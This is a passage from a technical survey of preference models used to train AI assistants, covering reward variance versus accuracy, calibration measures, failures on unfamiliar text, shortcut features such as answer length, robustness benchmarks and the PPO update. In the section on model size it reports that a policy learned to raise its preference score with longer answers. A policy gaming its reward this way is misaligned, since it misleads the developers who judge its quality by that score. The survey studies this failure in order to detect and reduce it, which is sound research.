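The accurate model ranks all three pairs of answers correctly, while the inaccurate model gets only two right because it scores the poor answer above the fair one. But the policy nearly always produces the good answer or the fair one, and the rewards for these differ by only 0.02 under the accurate model, compared with 2 under the inaccurate model. If the policy can adjust each answer's probability separately, training with the inaccurate model initially shifts probability from the fair answer to the good one 100 times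 as fast. The reward variance is 0.99 for the inaccurate model and 0.04 for the accurate one.

With best-of-n sampling, the accurate preference model has the advantage instead, because the method uses only the order in which a model ranks the answers. With either model, it keeps the good answer if it is drawn. The results differ only when the draws include both the fair and poor answers but not the good one. Sampling then keeps the fair answer with the accurate model and the poor answer with the inaccurate one. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate preference model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

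They proved that reinforcement learning can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate preference model and fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The theorem assumes that each possible answer has its own adjustable probability and that every training step follows the exact gradient. Neither assumption holds for real language models, so they also ran experiments. ArmoRM, a strong existing preference model, stood in for human judgement, and the policy was a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five preference models to imitate ArmoRM and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

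The sixth model was built to be perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.11. The other five ranked the policy's answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The policy improved significantly more slowly with the sixth model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imitation of ArmoRM even raised the true score, given by ArmoRM, faster than training on ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training on an imitation, the true score levelled off sooner and could decline, so the result mainly concerns how much a team gains from limited training. It also rests on a handful of preference models, one of which was built to show the effect.

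Razin and colleagues put every model's scores on a common scale before comparing them, so the differences in variance are not just differences in units. In preliminary tests, scaling up all the scores to increase their variance did not change the pattern. The researchers think this may be because training estimates each correction from a few sampled answers, and when the true signal is weak, multiplying it also multiplies the sampling noise.

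Most benchmarks measure accuracy on answers from systems other than the policy being trained, and the same experiments cast doubt on those figures. The imitation trained only on other models' answers got 76% of pairs from other models right, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. The imitation trained only on the policy's answers got 63% of pairs from other models right and 66% of the policy's. It would have ranked last of the five on a benchmark, but it had the highest variance and was the most accurate on the policy's answers, which it would have to score in training.

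### Matching the preference model to the policy

Malik and colleagues tested whether preference models that score high on RewardBench 2 give better results in use, and found that they largely do in best-of-n sampling. When 113 models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, the correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87.

Reinforcement learning produced different results. The researchers trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, using PPO with each of 17 preference models, and reported the best checkpoint from each run. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 results in the table come from a somewhat different set of tests, so figures can be compared only within a column.

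| Preference models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

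Very poor preference models produced poor policies. Above a score of about 50, greater accuracy brought no further gain, and the nine models in the first row all produced policies of nearly the same quality. The three preference models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to their being built on Meta's Llama assistant rather than on Tulu, the assistant being trained. The mismatch was fairly slight, since both assistants descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove the gap.

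The cause is still unclear. The Llama-based models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers from the same Tulu policy at the start of its training, so they could rank its early answers well. They may have given those answers scores that were too close together, which would fit the theory of Razin and colleagues, or they may have misjudged the new kinds of answer that appeared as the policy changed. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public preference models, they similarly found that the best preference model differed from one policy to another.

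Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring preference model to a model from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the finished preference model. This advice is sensible but not an established rule, because the experiment included only three mismatched models. Wang and colleagues successfully trained policies descended from Qwen3 with a preference model built on Qwen2.5. But that preference model was much larger than the policies, and the researchers didn't compare it with an equally strong one from the policies' lineage.

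### Preference models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues also trained preference models of four sizes on the same comparisons and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. On the original RewardBench, the models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2. The largest model made about 40% fewer errors than the smallest, although their scores differed by only 3.2 points.

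The difference was clearer in the policies. On ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to difficult requests, the largest preference model produced the best policy once the scoring corrected for style. The policy trained with the smallest one lost much of its apparent quality under that correction because it had learned to raise its preference score by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with the largest preference model also scored about 3% higher on a competition-mathematics test, while coding results differed by at most 1%.

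The preference models' ranking on RewardBench still didn't reliably predict the ranking of the policies trained with them. Wang and colleagues think that once scores pass 90, a preference model's susceptibility to tricks such as extra length matters more than another point of accuracy.

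## Checking whether preference scores are calibrated

Reinforcement learning responds to the gaps between scores as well as their order, so the gaps need to be the right size. Accuracy depends only on the order, so it can't show whether they are. Suppose a preference model ranks every pair correctly but makes the gaps three times too large for recipes. If 73% of people would prefer one recipe to another, it should score 1 point higher, but this model scores it 3 points higher. With the KL coefficient β at 1, the best policy would multiply the odds in favour of the better recipe by about 20, compared with 2.7 if the scores were correct.

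Calibration also lets a team interpret the reward a policy achieves. Bai and colleagues argued that if scores are well calibrated, a given reward should predict how often people prefer the policy's answers to a reference model's. This holds only if users resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range the calibration test covered.

### Building a reliability table

The test uses comparisons that the team kept out of training. For each one, the team subtracts the lower score from the higher and converts the difference into a probability with the logistic function. It then groups comparisons with similar differences into bins. In each bin, it compares the average predicted probability with the share of comparisons in which people chose the higher-scored answer. The table shows the result for 1,000 invented comparisons.

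| Average score difference | Comparisons | Predicted preference for the higher-scored answer | Observed preference | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 56% | 54% | 2 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 68% | 62% | 6 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 82% | 73% | 9 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 92% | 84% | 8 |
| 3.5 | 100 | 97% | 91% | 6 |

This model is overconfident, because people choose its favoured answer less often than it predicts. With an under-confident model, they would do so more often. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the table by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the comparisons:

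ECE = 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.30 × 9 + 0.10 × 8 + 0.10 × 6 = 6.1 points, or 0.061

The order of the answers can distort the calculation. Many datasets list the chosen answer first, so if a tester checks predictions of how often people choose the first answer, the observed rate will be 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of preference models that also estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, with opposite outcomes. Grouping pairs by the size of the score difference, as in the table, gives the same calibration error as counting both orders, because the reversed pairs mirror the originals.

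A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful model. If a preference model gives every answer the same score, it predicts 50% for every pair. When we count each pair in both orders, people choose the first answer exactly 50% of the time, so the ECE is zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score individual steps of reasoning, warns that models that collapse in this way can get a low ECE. The Brier score is better at detecting this problem. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The constant model scores 0.25, and the model in the table scores about 0.21. Even a perfectly calibrated model usually scores above zero, because people disagree.

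ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Bins with few comparisons are noisy. In the last row of the table, the observed 91% has a standard error of about 3 points, half the size of the gap. Bai and colleagues held out 35% of their data, about 49,000 comparisons, for the calibration test instead of their usual 5%.

### Anthropic's results in 2022

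Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. They took this as a reason to trust the scores as a reward, at least on data like the training data, but they also found serious failures once reinforcement learning pushed the scores much higher.

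The team dropped pairs with the weakest available preference, so a predicted 73% applies only to pairs on which a worker had a noticeable preference. If the team had included the near-ties, people would probably have chosen the higher-scored answer somewhat less often than the scores imply.

The fall in accuracy that Bai and colleagues saw among high-scoring answers could occur even if the scores were well calibrated. Such answers usually have similar scores, and if the average difference between two of them is 0.25, a well-calibrated model should be right only about 56% of the time.

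The other two reasons they gave were that sophisticated answers are hard to judge and that the training data contains too few of them. These could also make the model miscalibrated, if it remains confident about distinctions it hasn't learned to make. A separate reliability table for high-scoring pairs would help distinguish these cases. In either case, Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further training once a policy's scores were high enough.

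### Rescaling the scores

If a preference model is overconfident by a similar factor everywhere, there is a simple repair called temperature scaling. It divides every score difference by a number T, the temperature, before converting it into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))/T))

The team chooses the T that gives the best predictions on held-out comparisons, measured, for example, by the Brier score. A T above 1 makes the predictions less confident, and a T below 1 does the opposite. In the invented table, a T of 1.5 turns the predictions into 54%, 62%, 73%, 84% and 91%, which match the observed figures, though real data rarely fit this well.

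The team should then measure calibration on comparisons that it didn't use to choose T. *WildReward* (2026), for instance, fits a similar correction, with a slope and a constant, on half of a benchmark's comparisons and measures ECE on the other half.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested rescaling with a single temperature on language models used as content moderators, not on preference models. Every general-purpose model in the study was overconfident, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Rescaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the rates of false alarms and missed violations.

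Dividing by a positive number never changes which answer scores higher. In the invented example, people agree with the model's ranking in 684 of the 1,000 comparisons both before and after rescaling. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also tests isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never slopes downward. It can correct a model that is overconfident at one end of the scale and underconfident at the other, but it can't reverse a wrong ranking either.

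A single temperature would not fix the recipe problem. If the model exaggerates the gaps between recipes but is calibrated on other subjects, the best T leaves it overconfident about recipes and makes it underconfident about everything else. The correction also depends on the comparisons used to choose T, so it may fail on new kinds of input, including the answers that a policy learns to write during training.

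Dividing all the scores by a single temperature T leads to the same best policy as keeping the scores and multiplying β by T. With a T of 1.5, for example, a β of 0.1 has the effect of 0.15 on the original scores. A team that already tunes β by experiment therefore gains little in training from rescaling, which is more useful when someone needs to read the score differences as probabilities.

Even when preference scores are calibrated, the score of a single answer is not the probability that the answer is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. A safety filter that needs this probability requires a further calibration step.

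### Preferences that don't fit on one scale

Some calibration errors come from the Bradley–Terry model itself. If answer A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C, A must score 4 points above C. The model predicts that 88% of people prefer A to B, 88% prefer B to C, and 98% prefer A to C. People's choices may not follow this pattern.

In an invented group of 100 people, each person has a consistent ranking of three answers. Of these people, 76 rank the answers A, B, C, 12 rank them B, C, A, and 12 rank them C, A, B. Then 88% prefer A to B and 88% prefer B to C, but only 76% prefer A to C. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put each answer about 1.07 above the next. These scores predict 74.5% for the first two pairs and 89.5% for the third, and each prediction is wrong by 13.5 percentage points. Dividing the scores by a temperature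 can't improve the fit, because they are already the best-fitting scores.

The conflict is sharper if the three groups are the same size. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Preferences that run in a circle like this are intransitive. A single scale fits them best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair, as if people were indifferent, although two thirds of them agree on each choice.

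Experiments on other ranking data show a similar loss of calibration. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, predicted how people rank films and German political parties. Models that predicted each pair separately were well calibrated on pairs, but calibration became poor when the researchers converted those predictions into scores on a single scale. The film rankings came from star ratings, so no individual's film preferences could be circular. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from conflicting tastes and how much from inconsistencies in the separate models' predictions, and it didn't involve answers from an assistant.

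### Other meanings of calibration

Researchers also use "calibration" for properties that have little to do with predicted preferences. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer's calibrated reward as the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting as half. A team can estimate this share by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them.

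Suppose four sampled answers to one prompt score 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and four answers to another prompt score −2, 0, 2 and 4. A new answer that scores 1.25 on the first prompt beats three of the four, so its calibrated reward is 0.75. A new answer that scores 3 on the second prompt also beats three of the four, so it gets the same calibrated reward.

This conversion would fix the problem with the recipes, because stretching the gaps between scores doesn't change their order. But it discards the size of the gaps, which a pairwise calibration test is meant to check. On the first prompt, the new answer has only a 51% chance of being preferred to the sampled answer that scores 1.2 under the Bradley–Terry model, and the calibrated reward doesn't reflect how close they are. If such small differences are mostly noise, the policy may learn from the noise.

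Balashankar and colleagues instead aim to maximize the win rate, which is how often the trained policy's answer beats the starting model's. They show that the calibrated reward is the right one for this when training includes a KL penalty and the preference model decides the winner. In experiments with a separate judge, the calibrated reward improved win rates on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

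The Ties questions in RewardBench 2 test another property, which Malik and colleagues describe as being well calibrated between equally valid answers. A model earns one part of the score for ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the other part for doing so by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers.

Suppose the task is to name a colour of the rainbow. A preference model that scores "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0 passes both parts of the test. One that scores them 5, 2 and 1 passes only the first, because the spread of 3 between the right answers exceeds the margin of 1 over the wrong one. A policy trained on the second model would gain more reward by changing "green" to "red" than by changing "brown" to "green". Malik and colleagues designed the test to detect this risk, since a good reward should favour correctness more strongly than it discourages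 variety.

A preference model can pass the Ties test and still be badly calibrated in the pairwise sense. If we multiply the first model's scores by 10, it still passes but now predicts that 98% of people prefer "red" to "green". Overall accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the Ties score. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork preference model built on Qwen3 averaged 78.4 on the benchmark and scored 72.9 on Ties. A 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained averaged slightly less, 76.1, but scored 88.3 on Ties.

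### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly measure calibration on benchmarks where one answer is right by design. This can give a different result from a test against people's choices. Suppose a quarter of labellers overlook a factual error and choose the faulty answer. A model calibrated to the labellers' choices gives the accurate answer a 75% chance of being preferred. The benchmark counts the accurate answer as right every time, so the model appears 25 points under-confident.

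With that caution, the results for recent preference models are fairly good. *RewardUQ* covers models built on networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and trained on three datasets, and their ECE on the original RewardBench was usually below 0.10. The researchers chose the training settings partly for good calibration, limiting ECE to 0.05 on held-out data from one of the training sources, so models tuned only for accuracy might be less well calibrated. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, and their more certain predictions tended to be slightly overconfident.

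Thies and colleagues examined Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench 2, leaving out the Ties questions. They converted the scores of the four answers to each prompt into the probability that each was the best, then computed the expected calibration error (ECE). Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for questions about safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following exact instructions. The researchers suggest this is because quality varies more gradually in the first two domains, while a small slip in a calculation can make the whole answer wrong.

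The formula in the paper's appendix makes these results harder to interpret. It divides each answer's score by the sum of the four scores, whereas the standard conversion for a Bradley–Terry model first takes the exponential of each score. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, their probabilities would depend on the arbitrary zero point of each model's scores.

A different kind of preference model estimates the probability of each possible quality rating. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 26.7% for its baseline Qwen-2.5-32B and 5.2% for its best model of the same size. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9%. The test grouped ratings into bad, normal and good, and checked them against labels that GPT-4o and people had verified, so these errors aren't comparable with those from pairwise tests.

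None of this shows that better calibration produces a better assistant. Thies and colleagues leave the effect on language model training to future work, and *RewardUQ* excludes reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates on their own.

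## How preference models fail on unfamiliar text

A preference model can be accurate and well calibrated on held-out comparisons and still misjudge text unlike its training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt shifts, in which the requests differ from those in the training comparisons, from answer shifts, in which the requests are of the same kind but the answers come from a different source.

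Prompt shifts occur when a team trains a preference model on one kind of request, such as casual chat, and uses it on another, such as legal advice. Answer shifts occur when the answers come from a different language model than the one that wrote the training answers. A team can limit prompt shifts by choosing its training prompts carefully, but reinforcement learning always produces an answer shift because it changes what the policy writes.

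### Accuracy and calibration under each shift

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured shifts in prompts and shifts in answers separately. They first tested a preference model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on English summaries similar to its training data, which Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They then machine-translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German.

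| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did, and it made calibration worse. Machine translation can damage a summary, which may make the original label wrong, so the preference model's errors may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

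In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced a growing share of words. When they changed only a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on ordinary text. This improvement means little, because a model that gives nearly every pair a 50% chance is well calibrated on nonsense. Mildly unfamiliar answers are more dangerous because the model is still confident about them. The translated text gave results similar to changing about 15% of the words.

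Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The model apparently made little use of the original text when judging summaries of it. But the researchers tested only this one model, and its calibration was already poor on familiar text, so these effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

### Explicit and implicit preference models

A policy trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) is also an implicit preference model. It scores an answer by how much more probable training has made that answer. Lin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit preference models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on the same comparisons, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data.

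Explicit and implicit preference models did about equally well on familiar data, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of them, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The implicit model also did worse when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the answers, using ones from Llama 3 models. This may be because the implicit score depends on how well the network can generate an answer, which may be harder to learn than telling two answers apart.

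The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each scorer to label new answers for more rounds of DPO. After the first round, the policy had a 10.1% win rate against GPT-4, corrected for length. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and 11.1% with the implicit model's. They tested only one 2-billion-parameter policy, so the result is suggestive at most.

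### A wrong account of the US election

In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that their preference model strongly preferred a fluent but wrong account of the US election to an honest "I don't know". They explained that human-written answers lay outside the model's training data, because nearly all the answers in their comparisons came from language models.

The labelling may also have contributed, because workers did little fact-checking and could have preferred fluent false answers in the training data too. Such a strong preference means that the model was badly calibrated on this pair as well as wrong, although tests on the team's ordinary comparisons had found it well calibrated.

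### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts people's choices in the training data but doesn't itself make an answer good. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, expressions of confidence and template-like phrases as common examples. A limited set of comparisons can't rule out scoring rules that rely on shortcuts, because several rules may fit the same choices equally well.

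In an invented example, people choose the longer answer in 65% of the training pairs, usually because it contains more information. A preference model that responds only to length can get 65% of these pairs right and be perfectly calibrated by scoring the longer answer 0.62 points higher, which corresponds to a 65% chance that people prefer it. On questions where people prefer the shorter answer 60% of the time, the model's accuracy falls to 40%, but it still gives the longer answer a 65% chance.

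Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated which features preference models learn this way. They trained a 1-billion-parameter preference model 25 times on different subsets of the same data, with each comparison in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. For each comparison, they took the average probability that the models trained on it gave to the person's choice, and subtracted the average for the models that weren't. If the averages were 90% and 30%, the 60-point difference would mean that the models had to memorize the choice because they couldn't predict it from the other data.

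In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote an answer was among the features most strongly associated with memorization. The preference models had learned to favour the style of certain language models, and memorized the cases in which people chose the other answer. Favouring those styles works reasonably well within the dataset, because people also tended to prefer those models' answers, but it helps little with answers from a new language model or with two answers from the same one.

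The other dataset, which Verhoeven and colleagues call COMMUNITY, has no such differences because every answer to a prompt comes from the same language model. On this dataset, the preference models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. Almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers think the preference models were memorizing something about that group.

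The models predicted unseen choices more easily when the person preferred the longer or more complex answer, and had to memorize the exceptions. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs often had a very brief chosen answer, sometimes a single word. Choices were also easy to predict when people preferred an answer that complied with a request, but the models had to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal.

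These results are associations, so they don't prove that a preference model computes its scores from any of these features. Each comparison was missing from only five runs, so individual estimates are noisy. A smaller set of runs with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

### Changing the words but not the meaning

A preference model that relies on shortcuts may change its ranking when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this by applying 28 transformations to the original RewardBench. Some imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors and paraphrases. Others are deliberately awkward, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text, or adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct code and "good" after every line of the faulty code.

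All ten leading models tested, including three language models acting as judges, lost accuracy. Some transformations pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven scalar models, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so the benchmark's ranking was not reliable either.

One of the failures exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In its mathematics questions, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box, while the wrong one always puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one preference model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so at least part of its high score had come from recognizing the box.

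Accuracy doesn't change when a model still picks the better answer but assigns it a lower probability. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the probability that each model assigns to the better answer before and after a change. The paper audits 26 models with ten changes, five to the prompt and five to the answers. The effect size is the average drop in probability divided by the standard deviation of the drops. For example, an average drop of 5 points with a standard deviation of 20 points gives an effect size of 0.25.

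The researchers used a paired permutation test to check whether a fall could be due to chance. If the change has no systematic effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. They also corrected for running ten tests on every model, since some would otherwise look significant by chance.

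On chat questions, translating the answers significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt affected only three. This fits LeVine and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar answers do more harm than unfamiliar prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the project that led the 2025 RewardBench 2 table, was significantly less confident under six of the ten changes.

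*Reward Auditor* found that the models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, but *reWordBench* recorded some of its largest drops on mathematics and code. This is probably because *reWordBench* includes transformations aimed specifically at those subjects, whereas *Reward Auditor* used the same ten changes in every category.

Zang and colleagues also checked whether the audit predicted results in training. They took five preference models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one policy on clean text and another on altered text. The policy trained on altered text gave the better answer less often when the preference model's measured risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to make a correlation look stronger, and the sample was only ten models.

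### When the ranking should change

A preference model can also fail by keeping the same ranking of answers when a new prompt calls for a different one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark of 1,097 items. Each item has four acceptable answers in different styles and, for each answer, a prompt that makes it the best choice. In one item, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short formal answer, while a request for a talk to teenagers about community safety calls for a long casual one. Every prompt also has two paraphrases.

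The best of the 24 preference models that Zhou and Li tested got 70% of pairs right and picked the best of four answers 49% of the time. A model that ignored the requested style and always ranked the four answers in the same order would get 50% of pairs right, because each pair appears twice with opposite winners. It would pick the best answer for one of the four prompts, or 25%. The best model therefore responds to the requested style, but not dependably.

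It also gave the same full ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt only 58% of the time. A language model with 235 billion parameters, asked to rank the four answers, matched its accuracy but was consistent only 16% of the time, so larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. The benchmark also supports the comparison by Lin and colleagues. An explicit preference model from the Tulu 3 family got 63% of pairs right, and a DPO model from the same family got 55%.

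Language models wrote all the prompts and answers in *RMGAP*, and people inspected only a fifth of the items. The "right" answer is the one a language model designed the prompt for, and real users might disagree. Zhou and Li also didn't test whether a higher score leads to a better assistant.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make preference models more stable by training them to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They added a term to the loss:

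loss = (s(x, y) − target)² + α × (s(x, y) − s(x, y′))²

Here y′ is a paraphrase of the answer y, the target is a human rating, and α, usually 10, sets the weight on agreement between the two scores. Training used only paraphrases, but the model also became more stable under other transformations.

| RewardBench category | Standard model: original → transformed | Model trained on paraphrases: original → transformed |
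|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The paper's headline result is that the accuracy gap between original and transformed questions on difficult chat narrowed by about half, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original questions, while accuracy on the transformed ones rose by only 3.6 points. On safety, the new model was worse on both original and transformed questions. In the other three categories, accuracy on transformed text rose by a modest 3 to 4 points.

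When each preference model picked the best of 64 answers or chose examples for further training, the paraphrase-trained model's results won up to 59% of comparisons against the standard model's. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so it may have favoured a style that the training introduced.

### Keeping the hidden states under control

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a network computes for a text before its last layer. In a preference model, the last layer turns this list into a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Training on a limited set of comparisons can distort the hidden states and erase some of what the network had learned about language.

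*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) proposes keeping the original layer that predicts tokens alongside the new one that gives the score. Both layers use the same hidden states, and the network trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

In one version, the second term trains the network to generate the chosen answer, so the hidden states have to remain useful for writing text as well as scoring it. Zang and colleagues audited a model trained this way, GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg, and it still lost confidence significantly under six of their ten changes. They didn't audit an otherwise identical model without the extra loss, so their results can't show how much the method helped.

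*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces poor performance on unseen data to the norms (vector lengths) of the hidden states. An answer's score is the norm of its hidden state times the norm of the weights times the cosine of the angle between them. If the weights have a norm of 1 and two answers both have a cosine of 0.1, hidden states with norms of 10 and 50 give scores of 1 and 5. The Bradley–Terry loss always falls when the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one grows, so training can keep lengthening some hidden states, and the norms become widely dispersed.

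Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero, which the ordinary loss doesn't require. The penalty limits large scores only indirectly, since 10 and −10 also add up to zero, but they found that it reduced the dispersion of the norms.

The method did better than the baseline methods in all four combinations of familiar or new prompts with answers from familiar or new language models. On RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle differences in content and style, it improved accuracy on complex tasks by more than 5% compared with the ordinary loss. A policy trained with one of the paper's 8-billion-parameter preference models wrote answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. This would make sense if the preference model relied less on length.

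### Adding attribute scores

Another approach is to train one network on both comparisons and separate ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. A choice between two answers doesn't show whether the person preferred one for its length or its accuracy, but separate ratings can. An answer rated high for verbosity and low for correctness gives the network direct evidence that the two differ.

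Training a preference model on attribute ratings does not by itself make it reliable on unfamiliar text. Wu and colleagues trained their standard model on five ratings for each answer, but its accuracy on chat fell by 15 points when they transformed the text. A team that adds such ratings should still test the model on unfamiliar text.

### A test protocol

A team can check a preference model before using it for training in six steps:

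1. Collect human labels for four test sets that combine familiar and new prompts with answers from familiar and new language models. With 500 pairs in each, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so only differences of about 6 points or more between sets are clear.
2. Make a separate reliability table for each set. Look especially for overconfidence on new answers.
3. Reword the answers without changing their meaning, using paraphrases, synonyms, a different layout and any other language the assistant will use. Compare the probabilities before and after with a paired test. About 155 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2 in a single one-sided test at the 5% level, and testing several changes at once requires more.
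4. Compare accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer answer with accuracy on pairs where they chose the shorter one. Do the same for formatting, refusals and the language model that wrote the answer. A large gap suggests a shortcut.
5. Rewrite some prompts to make a different answer the best one, and check that the ranking changes accordingly.
6. Repeat the tests during reinforcement learning with new labels on the current policy's answers, because a model that passed at the start may fail on what the policy learns to write.

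## Optimizing the assistant and measuring when it goes too far

A preference model that passes these tests can serve as the reward. As training continues, the policy's answers score higher, but at some point a higher score stops meaning a better answer. To find that point, researchers need to measure how far the policy has moved from where it started and judge its answers with something other than the preference model used in training.

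### One update of PPO

In each round of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates a new batch of answers. An answer's reward is its preference score minus the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts this reward from the prompt and the answer so far. The advantage, A, is the actual reward minus the predicted one. If the value function predicts 1.5 and the answer receives 2.3, the advantage is 0.8, and the update should make the answer's tokens more probable. As *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, PPO usually estimates advantages with a refinement called generalized advantage estimation, which combines the value function's predictions at successive points in the answer.

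The update compares each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that wrote the answers:

r = π(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

PPO then adjusts the policy to maximize the average over all tokens of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. Bai and colleagues set ε at 0.2. For a token that had a probability of 10%, the objective therefore stops rising once the probability reaches 12% if the advantage is positive, or 8% if it is negative. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that without such a limit the updates would be excessively large.

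Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms allows the objective to correct an update that went in the wrong direction. Suppose a token has an advantage of −1, but its probability has risen from 10% to 15%. The clipped term is −1.2 and doesn't change if the probability moves slightly, so on its own it would provide no gradient to correct the mistake. The unclipped term is −1.5, which is lower, so the objective uses it and pushes the probability back down.

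PPO can make several passes over a batch of answers before collecting new ones. Bai and colleagues used one to four passes and found that more passes usually made training more stable.

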